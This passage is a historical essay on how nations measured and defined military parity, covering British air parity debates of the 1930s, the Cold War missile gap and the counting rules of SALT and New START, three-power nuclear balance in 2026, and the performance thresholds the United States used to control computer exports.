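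Scheme C also provided for parity in first-line aircraft but not in reserves. The Air Staff defended the estimate of 1,500 by arguing that Germany could not support more by that date with proper reserves, maintenance and trained men. The estimate therefore assumed substantial German reserves, while Scheme C again bought very few for Britain. If everything had gone to plan, Germany would have been able to fight for longer with the same number of first-line aircraft.

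Clement Attlee, speaking for the Labour opposition in the May debate, asked for a "measuring rod" to show how large the air force should be. The government gave two reasons for expanding, national defence and Britain's duty to help the League of Nations restrain an aggressor, and he pointed out that these required different calculations. A country that expects to fight alone has to compare its own strength with its rival's, while a member of an alliance has to count the strength of all the allies together, and parity between any two countries may not matter. Labour wanted the second calculation, but Attlee did not attempt it, and the result would have depended on which countries fought.

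### More than numbers

In February 1936 the Cabinet approved Scheme F, which raised the home first line to 1,736 aircraft by March 1939. This was 15% more than Scheme C on the government's chosen measure, and added only one squadron to Scheme C's 123. The planned changes to the force were much larger than these figures suggest. Medium bombers would replace light ones, and the government set aside £50 million for reserves, which were to reach 225% of first-line strength, or about 3,900 aircraft for the home force. Car manufacturers would build "shadow factories" to produce engines and airframes.

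The aircraft were changing too. The best British bomber of 1934, the Heyford, could carry 1,500 pounds of bombs on a round trip of about 750 miles. The Wellington of 1939 could carry 4,500 pounds for 1,200 miles, at 235 miles per hour instead of 137. A squadron that replaced its Heyfords with Wellingtons could deliver three times the bomb load over a longer distance with no change in its first-line strength.

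Re-equipment slowed the growth in aircraft numbers, because new types took longer to reach the squadrons than old ones. France had put numbers first, rushing into orders between 1933 and 1935. It quickly received hundreds of aircraft, but by 1938 its air force was unfit to fight Germany's. Britain had some of the same trouble with Scheme C. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, later told the Commons that about 1,500 aircraft were available by July 1937, four months late, but that they were not modern types. He added that nobody had promised they would be, according to Hansard (1938). In Churchill's account, the government had promised that the squadrons would have the latest aircraft and full reserves, but now did not expect to finish re-equipping them until March 1939.

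Meanwhile the Air Staff had begun to seek more expansion than the Cabinet would approve, a reversal of their earlier positions. In February 1937 the Cabinet rejected a new Air Ministry plan, though it agreed to provide more airfields, pilots and skilled tradesmen. Later that year it rejected another plan because of its cost. The Air Staff responded with a cheaper version, which the Cabinet was still considering in March 1938.

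### "A delusion and a snare"

Neville Chamberlain, who had succeeded Baldwin as Prime Minister in 1937, opened the defence debate of 7 March 1938. Captain Harold Balfour had asked whether Scheme F would still give Britain parity in first-line strength. Chamberlain replied that Baldwin's pledge had been much broader, as it was about "air strength and air power". He acknowledged that people had often used first-line strength as a yardstick, but now said that measuring air power by it alone was "a delusion and a snare".

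The measure left out reserves, factories, raw materials, training, the quality of aircraft and anti-aircraft defence, in which Chamberlain included any "special devices" that a country might have developed. It also left out the pilots' morale and, in the language of the time, their "racial temperament". Chamberlain recalled Napoleon's view that morale counted for three times as much as physical strength. The count was also uncertain, because it was hard to decide which machines and squadrons belonged in the first line. Balfour added that some governments might include aircraft of no use in war, for political effect.

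Air power was itself only one element of defence, he went on, and the government had to consider the country's resources as a whole.

Churchill answered that the government had chosen the measure. When he had warned about German strength four years earlier, ministers had told him to look at first-line strength. He doubted that anyone would be proposing a new standard if Britain had done well on the old one, or that Britain would do better on the new one. He asked whether it had a great lead in reserves, bombs, factories or anti-aircraft defence.

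Churchill's definition of first-line strength was more demanding than Baldwin's. He meant the number of aircraft that a country could put into action on a given date and keep in action for months, despite heavy losses. That number depends on reserves, trained crews and factory output. It is a better measure of fighting power, but an outsider cannot measure it by counting aircraft on airfields.

Churchill therefore worked from spending figures. He put German defence spending at £900 million for 1938 and assumed that three quarters of it, which he gave as £625 million, went on everything except the air force and navy. After deducting £35 million for the navy, he had £240 million for the air force, against a little over £100 million in Britain. Three quarters of £900 million is actually £675 million, which would leave the German air force £190 million, still nearly twice the British figure.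 Churchill called his conclusions "highly speculative" and looked for a second source. General Maxime Weygand, a former head of the French army, had recently credited Germany with 3,000 first-line aircraft, Britain with 1,500, Italy with 1,200 and France with 1,000. Scheme C had been based on a supposed French strength of 1,500.

Balfour agreed with Chamberlain that the old pledge was too vague, but he still wanted some measure of air strength. He warned that a future government could do very little and then claim that the country's industrial potential made up for its lack of aircraft. He suggested counting "squadron strength", the modern aircraft that the RAF could put into the air and keep there with efficient pilots. He admitted that any definition had weaknesses, but this one was meant to let the House "call the executive to book". A compute threshold similarly measures danger badly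 but gives people outside a company something to check.

Three days later Chamberlain refused to define parity for Oliver Simmonds, another Conservative member. He said the policy was to create an air force that would be "an effective instrument for our purpose", taking all relevant circumstances into account. Simmonds then asked whether Britain's inferiority in first-line aircraft was temporary or had become government policy. Attlee asked how Baldwin had managed to talk so freely about parity if its meaning was so hard to find, according to Hansard.

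### Better measurement or an excuse?

Chamberlain's new standard was arguably a better measure. It followed a review of the whole defence programme that he had started in 1937 as Chancellor of the Exchequer. Inskip and the heads of the armed services carried out the review, comparing the cost of rearmament with the country's labour, factories and finances. Chamberlain told the House that a country able to endure a long war could deter an enemy hoping for a short one. Spending everything on aircraft at once might damage the exports and credit needed to pay for a long war.

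The review also changed the RAF's purpose. In December 1937 Inskip advised the Cabinet that the force's first task was to prevent a German knock-out blow rather than deliver one, so it did not need to match Germany bomber for bomber. Fighters were also cheaper than bombers. He was more cautious in public, telling the Commons in March that the government was strengthening its fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but that relying on them alone would be "a profound mistake", because bombing the enemy's airfields would make the fighters' work easier.

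If Britain mainly needed to stop bombers, equality in bombers was the wrong target. H. B. Lees-Smith, a Labour member, recalled a German raid on London near the end of the First World War in which 10 of 30 bombers were lost. He believed such losses had ended the raids, though Churchill credited the Allied advance in France. A force of 900 bombers that loses a third of its aircraft on each raid, with no replacements, has 267 left after three raids. At a 5% loss rate, it has about 770. A defence that can raise the loss rate from 5% to a third therefore does more than several hundred extra British bombers would, but a comparison of first-line strength does not measure it.

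Radar was likely to raise that rate. British scientists had been developing it in secret since 1935, and it allowed controllers on the ground to direct fighters towards approaching bombers. Chamberlain's "special devices" and the defences that Inskip said he "must not mention this evening" almost certainly included radar. The government thus had a real reason to think that Britain was safer than it appeared from the numbers, and good grounds for keeping that reason secret.

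On most of Chamberlain's other factors, however, Churchill was right about the position in March 1938. British factories delivered only 158 aircraft in April. More than three years earlier, German factories were already producing about 200 a month, though that figure included civil machines. Britain had bought few reserves before Scheme F, which still had a year to run. Most of London's barrage balloons, which trailed cables to obstruct bombers, had arrived, but recruiting for the squadrons to fly them was not due to begin until May. A full assessment of air power would probably have made Britain look worse than the first-line figures did, except in the quality of its newest aircraft and in radar, which was secret and could not be tabulated.

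The government's actions also suggest that it still thought numbers mattered. German troops entered Austria five days after Chamberlain's speech, and within days the Cabinet approved the larger of the Air Staff's two plans and brought its dates forward. It also dropped the rule that rearmament must not interfere with ordinary trade. After the crisis over Czechoslovakia that September, it adopted a further programme, running to 1942, that emphasised fighters and heavy bombers.

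By September 1939 the RAF had 1,476 first-line aircraft at home and 435 overseas, according to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*. The home force was still smaller than the 1,512 that Scheme C had promised for March 1937. Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft, 1.9 times the British total and 2.4 times the number at home. However, Britain had reached parity in production, at nearly 800 aircraft a month, and in a long war production would matter more than first-line strength.

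In the summer of 1940 the RAF defeated the German air offensive against Britain with the smaller force, using radar and modern fighters. That supports Chamberlain's view that first-line strength was a poor guide to air power, but it doesn't show that he dropped the measure for that reason. Baldwin had already told the House in May 1935 that reserves, training and morale mattered as well as numbers, yet the government kept the numerical target until Britain was clearly missing it.

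The redefinition was therefore both a better measurement and an excuse. Its main fault was that the House could not tell whether the air force met the new standard. "An effective instrument for our purpose" is a standard of sufficiency, like the one Nixon adopted in 1969, but Chamberlain offered no criteria for meeting it, whereas Nixon's advisers wrote down criteria that planners could test.

On 7 March, Churchill had accepted that ministers could not discuss the details in public, where foreign governments would read them, and had asked for an inquiry independent of the government to examine them in private. If its report was too sensitive to publish, the Prime Minister could share it in confidence with the leaders of the other parties. Such an inquiry could have considered radar, reserves and factory output without revealing them to Germany.

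## Nuclear parity between unlike forces

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared in February 1959 that mass production had begun. That year Neil McElroy, the US Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Americans called this expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

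Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history of the episode for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), set the forecasts of February 1960 beside the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
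| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The forecasts were based on production capacity. The low figures assumed that one factory was making the missiles, and the high figures assumed two. In January 1960 a new Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

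Soviet intentions were no easier to estimate. According to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian, analysts had too little direct evidence and relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas, the usual practices of Soviet arms factories and their own sense of the programme's pace. They also calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be useful. Of the three forecasts for mid-1963, the Army and Navy favoured 200 launchers, the Director of Central Intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700.

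Nobody had found an operational Soviet launch site. A working group examined about 95 suspected locations in early 1960 and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of about 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force replied that the United States was not looking in the right places. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960.

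The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of sites was evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. He was right, though the Army also stood to gain from a low figure. The Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs, and it could use a high estimate of the Soviet force to argue for buying more of them, probably with money taken from the other services.

Satellites settled the dispute, returning their first usable photographs in August 1960 and covering an ICBM site that December. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By September, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This was still too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 for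 mid-1963 included the true figure of 91.

The Soviet Union had built few ICBMs because its first model, the SS-6, was enormous and could not stay fueled for long. Analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. No one could have learned of that decision by estimating factory capacity. The Soviet Union did, however, have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) blames American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners shared their priorities. James Schlesinger, who later became Secretary of Defense, thought the German invasion of 1941 had made the Soviet Union worry most about an attack from Western Europe.

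### Four formulas for equality

The Soviet Union did catch up later. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) in 1967, and then stopped adding launchers. The Soviet Union overtook it in ICBMs in 1970 and in SLBM launchers in 1974–75, according to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976). American officials used several terms for this new situation.

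"Sufficiency", as Nixon had used the word since 1969, meant having enough to deter an attack. "Rough parity" meant that neither country had a clear overall lead. The CIA applied this term to the mid-1970s and contrasted that period with the mid-1960s, when the United States had led on every simple numerical measure.

*SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Defense Department's official history, defines strategic parity differently, as a condition in which each side could suffer a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This definition describes mutual deterrence, so forces of 1,000 missiles and 300 missiles could be at parity if enough of each survived.

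"Essential equivalence" was a negotiating goal, meaning overall equality without equality in every category. In November 1972 Nixon instructed American negotiators to seek it in "central strategic systems", the long-range missiles and bombers based at home or at sea. He also required equal numbers of ICBMs and equal total throw-weight, the weight that missiles can carry towards their targets. Each side could otherwise choose its own mix of weapons.

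Officials disagreed about what was essential. Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, cared most about throw-weight. His deputy, William Clements, defined the term as equal totals and equal rights to build ICBMs, including the heaviest ones. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked colleagues whether equality meant equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to strike first, to strike back, or to destroy the other side's society. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975) that the Defense Department was demanding strict equality in whichever characteristics the United States was behind.

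The Soviet formula was "equal security", which took into account all the threats each country faced. For the Soviet Union, these included American aircraft and missiles in Europe, the British and French nuclear forces, and China. On this view, two countries with 2,000 long-range weapons each are not equally secure if one also faces 500 belonging to its rival's allies. American negotiators wanted to exclude weapons based in Europe from the count because they were important to NATO. Carde (1984), in *Counterforce Deadlock*, adds that Soviet leaders disliked the American idea of "strategic equilibrium" because it implied that history had stopped moving in communism's favour.

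### A different leader for each unit

The CIA's comparison of November 1976 shows how much the result depended on the unit of account:

| Unit | What it measures | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | Long-range missiles and bombers | Soviet Union |
| Warheads | Missile warheads and bomber weapons | United States |
| Throw-weight | Weight that the missiles can carry | Soviet Union |
| Explosive yield | Megatons, adjusted for the area they would damage | Soviet Union |
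| Power against missile silos | Yield and accuracy combined | United States |

The leads were large. According to a paper written shortly before the SALT II treaty and published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the United States had over 2,000 launchers and 10,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union had over 2,500 launchers and 5,000 warheads. That is about five warheads per American launcher and two per Soviet launcher. In early 1974, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the Soviet advantage in missile throw-weight at up to 120%.

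Comparing two missiles shows where the differences came from. The Soviet SS-9 carried one warhead of 25 megatons, and the American Minuteman III carried three of 0.2 megatons each. If each country has one of its missiles, the two are equal in launchers, the United States leads three to one in warheads, and the Soviet Union leads about 42 to one in total yield.

That last ratio exaggerates the difference in destruction, because the area an explosion damages grows more slowly than its yield. Analysts usually adjust for this by raising each warhead's yield to the power of two thirds. The SS-9 then scores 25^(2/3), or about 8.5, and the Minuteman III scores 3 × 0.2^(2/3), or about 1.0, which reduces the Soviet lead to about eight to one.

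Accuracy matters more against a missile silo, a buried shaft that only a very close explosion can destroy. The usual formula scores a warhead by dividing its adjusted yield by the square of its typical miss distance. Halving that distance quadruples the score, as would multiplying the yield by eight. According to Time, American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of their targets, while the Pentagon thought Soviet ones could do no better than half a mile.

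Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, told Time that American hawks based their arguments on throw-weight and doves based theirs on warheads. Both sides had reasons for their choice of measure. Each warhead can attack only one target, so the number of warheads limits how many targets a force can hit. The United States led in warheads because it had been the first to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets.

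Schlesinger thought this lead was temporary, since a country with bigger missiles could later divide their payload among more warheads. In *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975*, Schlesinger (1974) warned that new missiles could raise Soviet ICBM throw-weight from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million, enough with MIRVs for about 7,000 warheads of one or two megatons each. If accurate, that many warheads could destroy the Minuteman silos. He also dismissed the American lead at sea, because the small warheads on Poseidon, the newest submarine missile, could not destroy Soviet silos.

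Kissinger and his staff preferred to count launchers, MIRVed missiles and warheads, largely because they expected the Soviet Union to negotiate about them. In August 1974 he suggested offering the Soviet Union a lead in launchers in exchange for an American lead in MIRVed missiles, but Schlesinger refused. The Soviet Union also had an interest in counting launchers, because it had more of them.

Pentagon officials recognised a weakness of throw-weight in 1972. As guidance improved, a missile would need less yield, and eventually less throw-weight, to destroy a silo. The officials believed only limits on accuracy could protect Minuteman, but accuracy is much harder to observe than missile size.

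### The agreements as counting rules

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972. It limited launchers, which for land-based missiles meant silos. According to NATO (1973), the United States had a ceiling of 1,054 ICBM launchers and a baseline of 656 submarine launchers, for a total of 1,710. The Soviet Union had a ceiling of 1,618 ICBM launchers and a baseline of 740 submarine launchers, for a total of 2,358. By retiring older launchers, the United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union could increase its own to 950.

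Satellites could photograph silos, and each country could count the other's submarines and their launch tubes. The photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, just as a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Limiting launchers rather than warheads therefore let each side check the other without sending inspectors.

SALT I did not limit warheads, accuracy, bombers or cruise missiles. American negotiators accepted a lower ceiling because the United States led in the first three. The New Yorker's *The SALT Process* (1979), an essay by a member of the Senate intelligence committee, points out that the agreement limited missile silos and not the weapons that kill people. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in July 1979 that each country had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

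The agreement also failed to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its missiles with larger ones. It limited how much silos could be enlarged, and American officials thought this would prevent the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. But Soviet engineers fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. When the State Department complained, Soviet officials correctly replied that nothing in the agreement forbade it.

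In September 1972 Congress approved the agreement with an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson. It urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson's support mattered because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment made numerical equality the political test of an agreement, although the existing inequality had compensated for uncounted American advantages.

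In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The new count included bombers and distinguished MIRVed missiles from other missiles, but it still did not limit the number of warheads. A country could have 3,960 warheads on the 1,320 vehicles if each carried three, or 13,200 if each carried ten.

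The ceilings were also high. During earlier planning, American officials had estimated that the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union about 2,500. A limit of 2,400 required the Soviet Union to remove about 100 and allowed the United States to add about 200, an increase Kissinger had doubted Congress would pay for. In *Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III*, a study for the Air Force, Hoehn (1979) notes that the ceilings settled the complaint about equality but were too high to protect the Minuteman missiles.

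SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 but the Senate never approved, added rules for warheads that satellites could not see. It counted every launcher of a type tested with a MIRVed missile as MIRVed, even if a particular launcher held a single warhead. It also limited the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM to the most that type had carried in tests. Each side could observe the other's tests, so these rules were a practical way to set an upper limit.

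Hoehn identified another gap in SALT II, which limited launchers and so let either country store spare missiles outside them. The United States was meanwhile planning the MX, a missile that would be hard to find. In September 1979 President Carter proposed moving each of 200 MX missiles unpredictably among its own set of about two dozen launching places. The Soviet Union would have had to verify that some 4,800 possible positions held only 200 missiles, without learning which positions were occupied. A force that is easy to count can be easy to attack, so Carter's plan was meant to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without being able to target them.

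New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, finally counted warheads. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors could visit bases and check how many warheads a selected missile actually carried.

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers did not normally have nuclear weapons on board, so a count of loaded weapons would often have been zero. Bombers are also slower than missiles and less useful for a surprise attack on silos. But the rule left out most of the weapons that bombers could deliver. The treaty also did not count warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

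A hypothetical country shows the effect of these rules. It has 300 ICBMs with one warhead each, 200 ICBMs with three each, 200 submarine missiles with ten each, and 50 bombers that can each carry ten weapons, the largest load the CIA assumed for an American B-52 in 1976. The country then puts three warheads on each of the 300 single-warhead ICBMs.

| Count | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| SALT I: missile launchers | 700 | 700 |
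| Vladivostok: delivery vehicles | 750 | 750 |
| Vladivostok: vehicles with multiple warheads | 400 | 700 |
| New START: deployed warheads | 2,950 | 3,550 |
| All weapons the force could deliver | 3,400 | 4,000 |

The country has added 600 warheads without changing its total under SALT I. Only the New START rule shows the whole increase, but it leaves out 450 bomber weapons in both cases.

### When both sides can retaliate

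Schlesinger told Congress in 1974 that neither country could disarm the other by striking first, or hope to become able to. If so, an extra thousand warheads would probably have gained either side little. In 1965 Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had estimated that the ability to destroy a quarter to a third of an attacker's population and about two thirds of its industry would be an effective deterrent. The number of weapons this requires depends on the targets and on how many of the weapons a first strike would destroy.

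Kissinger made a similar point in 1973, when he asked what difference vulnerable ICBMs would make if the bombers and submarines could survive. Even in the Pentagon's pessimistic forecasts of the late 1970s, the American forces remaining after a Soviet first strike could still cause enormous damage.

Melvin Laird, Secretary of Defense until early 1973, argued on military grounds that in a limited nuclear war, the side with more missiles could escalate more times while keeping enough in reserve to destroy the other's cities. A president who knew his side had fewer might back down in a crisis. Laird's argument depends on leaders continuing to compare their remaining missiles after nuclear weapons have been used. It also depends on a successful Soviet attack on Minuteman, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered extremely difficult, if not impossible.

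The political argument for parity is that a country can lose influence if others believe it is weaker. Schlesinger wanted equivalence that the Soviet Union and "third audiences" could see. Hoehn reports that the prospect of parity led some American allies to question whether the United States would still risk nuclear war to defend them. According to Carde, Soviet leaders valued parity as recognition that the United States could no longer blackmail them, as they felt it had during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

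The missile gap offers some evidence, because many people believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. In Washington, senators including John Kennedy used this belief to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy. The belief helped Khrushchev less abroad. During the same period he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Germany, but Parkinson and Potter observe that his campaign faded when NATO stayed united. The Soviet Union backed down in Cuba, but the United States had both a large nuclear lead and stronger conventional forces nearby, so the crisis cannot show how much the nuclear lead mattered.

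Perceptions of weakness therefore seem to have political effects, though these are clearer in a country's own politics than in its rival's success. Officials also help to create these perceptions. If a government keeps announcing that throw-weight is decisive, its allies will worry about throw-weight. Such worries give a government a political reason to match whichever number people are watching, but they aren't evidence that it is the right number. Equal ceilings, for example, addressed Jackson's complaint but left the silos as vulnerable as before.

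### Three nuclear powers in 2026

By the time New START expired on 5 February 2026, its limits had become harder to check. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing them after the treaty expired, but President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

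Nothing formal has replaced the limits. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months. Even if it existed, that period ended in August. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement since New START expired.

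On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check the freeze fairly easily, but without inspections both countries would again have to estimate how many warheads each missile carries.

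The United States now insists on including China. Estimates in 2025 put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads, and the US Defense Department expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. According to Kommersant, this growth is why Washington refused to extend the old limits. China has resisted a three-way treaty, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) links its reluctance to its much smaller arsenal. A treaty that froze the existing ratio would make China's inferiority permanent, which was Japan's complaint about the naval ratios in the 1930s. Equal ceilings near the old American and Russian level would allow China to more than double its forces.

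Some Americans worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time. The United States could try to match their combined strength, as Britain once tried to match the next two largest navies. One country can do this if it is much richer than its rivals, but three countries cannot each match the combined strength of the other two.

Suppose the United States and Russia each have 1,550 warheads and China has 600. To match the other two combined, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then needs 2,750 to meet the same standard, after which the United States needs 3,350. Each country's new total exceeds the other's by 600, so the race continues even if China adds no warheads. If China adopts the same standard after Russia's first increase, it needs 4,900.

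If the United States has at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia has at least as many as the United States and China together, adding the two conditions shows that China can have none. Parity among three powers can instead mean equal numbers, but each power will then face twice its own strength if the other two act together.

Equal security adds still more weapons to the count. The Kremlin wants future talks to take the British and French arsenals into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the total, so the size of one of those arsenals is now less certain.

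Three countries can all have sufficient forces even though they cannot each match the other two combined. In a 1960 example, Schelling assumed that 100 surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. On those assumptions, if each country has 400 missiles, two of them can together fire 800 at the third, or two at each missile. A quarter of the third country's missiles, or 100, would be expected to survive, and the attackers would have none left. Each country would therefore have enough missiles to deter the other two, despite being outnumbered two to one.

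## Performance limits on exported computers and chips

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and these restrictions are the oldest compute thresholds. Unlike the ceilings in arms treaties, they do not require the rival's consent, and their aim is to keep the United States ahead of the rival rather than equal to it.

Western governments first coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, added their own agreement. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes the controls of that period as fairly simple, because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them.

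### Millions of theoretical operations per second

By the early 1990s, the United States set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the speeds of a computer's processors into one score, which officials could calculate from the design without running a program. A higher score meant more raw speed but did not show how well a computer would perform a particular task, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

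MTOPS measured only speed, so a computer just under the limit could often finish the same calculation as one twice as fast by running twice as long.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The later limits in this table applied to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

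| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Increase in civilian limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

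The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or doubled about once a year. For the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, it stayed at 6 MTOPS, which was nearly a complete ban. The Intel 386, a personal computer processor from 1985, ran at roughly that speed.

### Why the limit kept rising

Ordinary computers repeatedly exceeded the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. If the limit had stayed at that level, exporters would have needed a licence for almost every office computer.

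A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls because fast computers were spreading around the world. The government relied on this study when it raised the limit in 1996. GAO later objected that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not examined how countries of concern might use them.

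Officials usually set the new limit just above the performance of the next machine they expected to reach the mass market. In August 2000, for example, they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains that controls work best just above the level that buyers can already reach through suppliers outside the United States.

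The January 2002 increase did not meet that standard. The government justified the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for it. Commerce officials had relied on what the computer industry told them and had not done their own formal study of foreign supply.

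Since 1998 the law had required the president, before raising the limit, to report to Congress on the foreign availability of the newly permitted computers, their possible military uses, and the effect on national security. The president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although a study for the government had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. GAO also complained that officials had justified the 1999 increase with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined.

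Buyers could also link many small machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that scored up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single computer. The next month the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, which was above the clusters' scores but did not prevent anyone from building them.

Clusters could not fully replace supercomputers. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine. The State Department nevertheless defended the 2002 increase by arguing that buyers could use clusters instead. If the Defense Department was right, the old limit was still keeping useful machines from China and Russia, and the increase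 allowed them to be exported.

The government also had trouble finding out how buyers used the computers. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM machines for its nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, and agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines that no longer needed a licence.

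### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance to implement a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed quickly for sound and video. These operations could double a computer's score without making it any better at scientific work. The formula also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were more valuable for military research.

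The new measure counted only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplied the peak speed of each processor by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and added up the results. The limit for third-tier countries was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

A vector machine therefore reached the limit at 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 teraflops, and any other machine at 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 teraflops. The Bureau described the lower weight as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of tasks. Like the naval yardstick of 1929, the measure used contestable weights to combine unlike things into one total, but the Bureau published its weights, so exporters could check the result.

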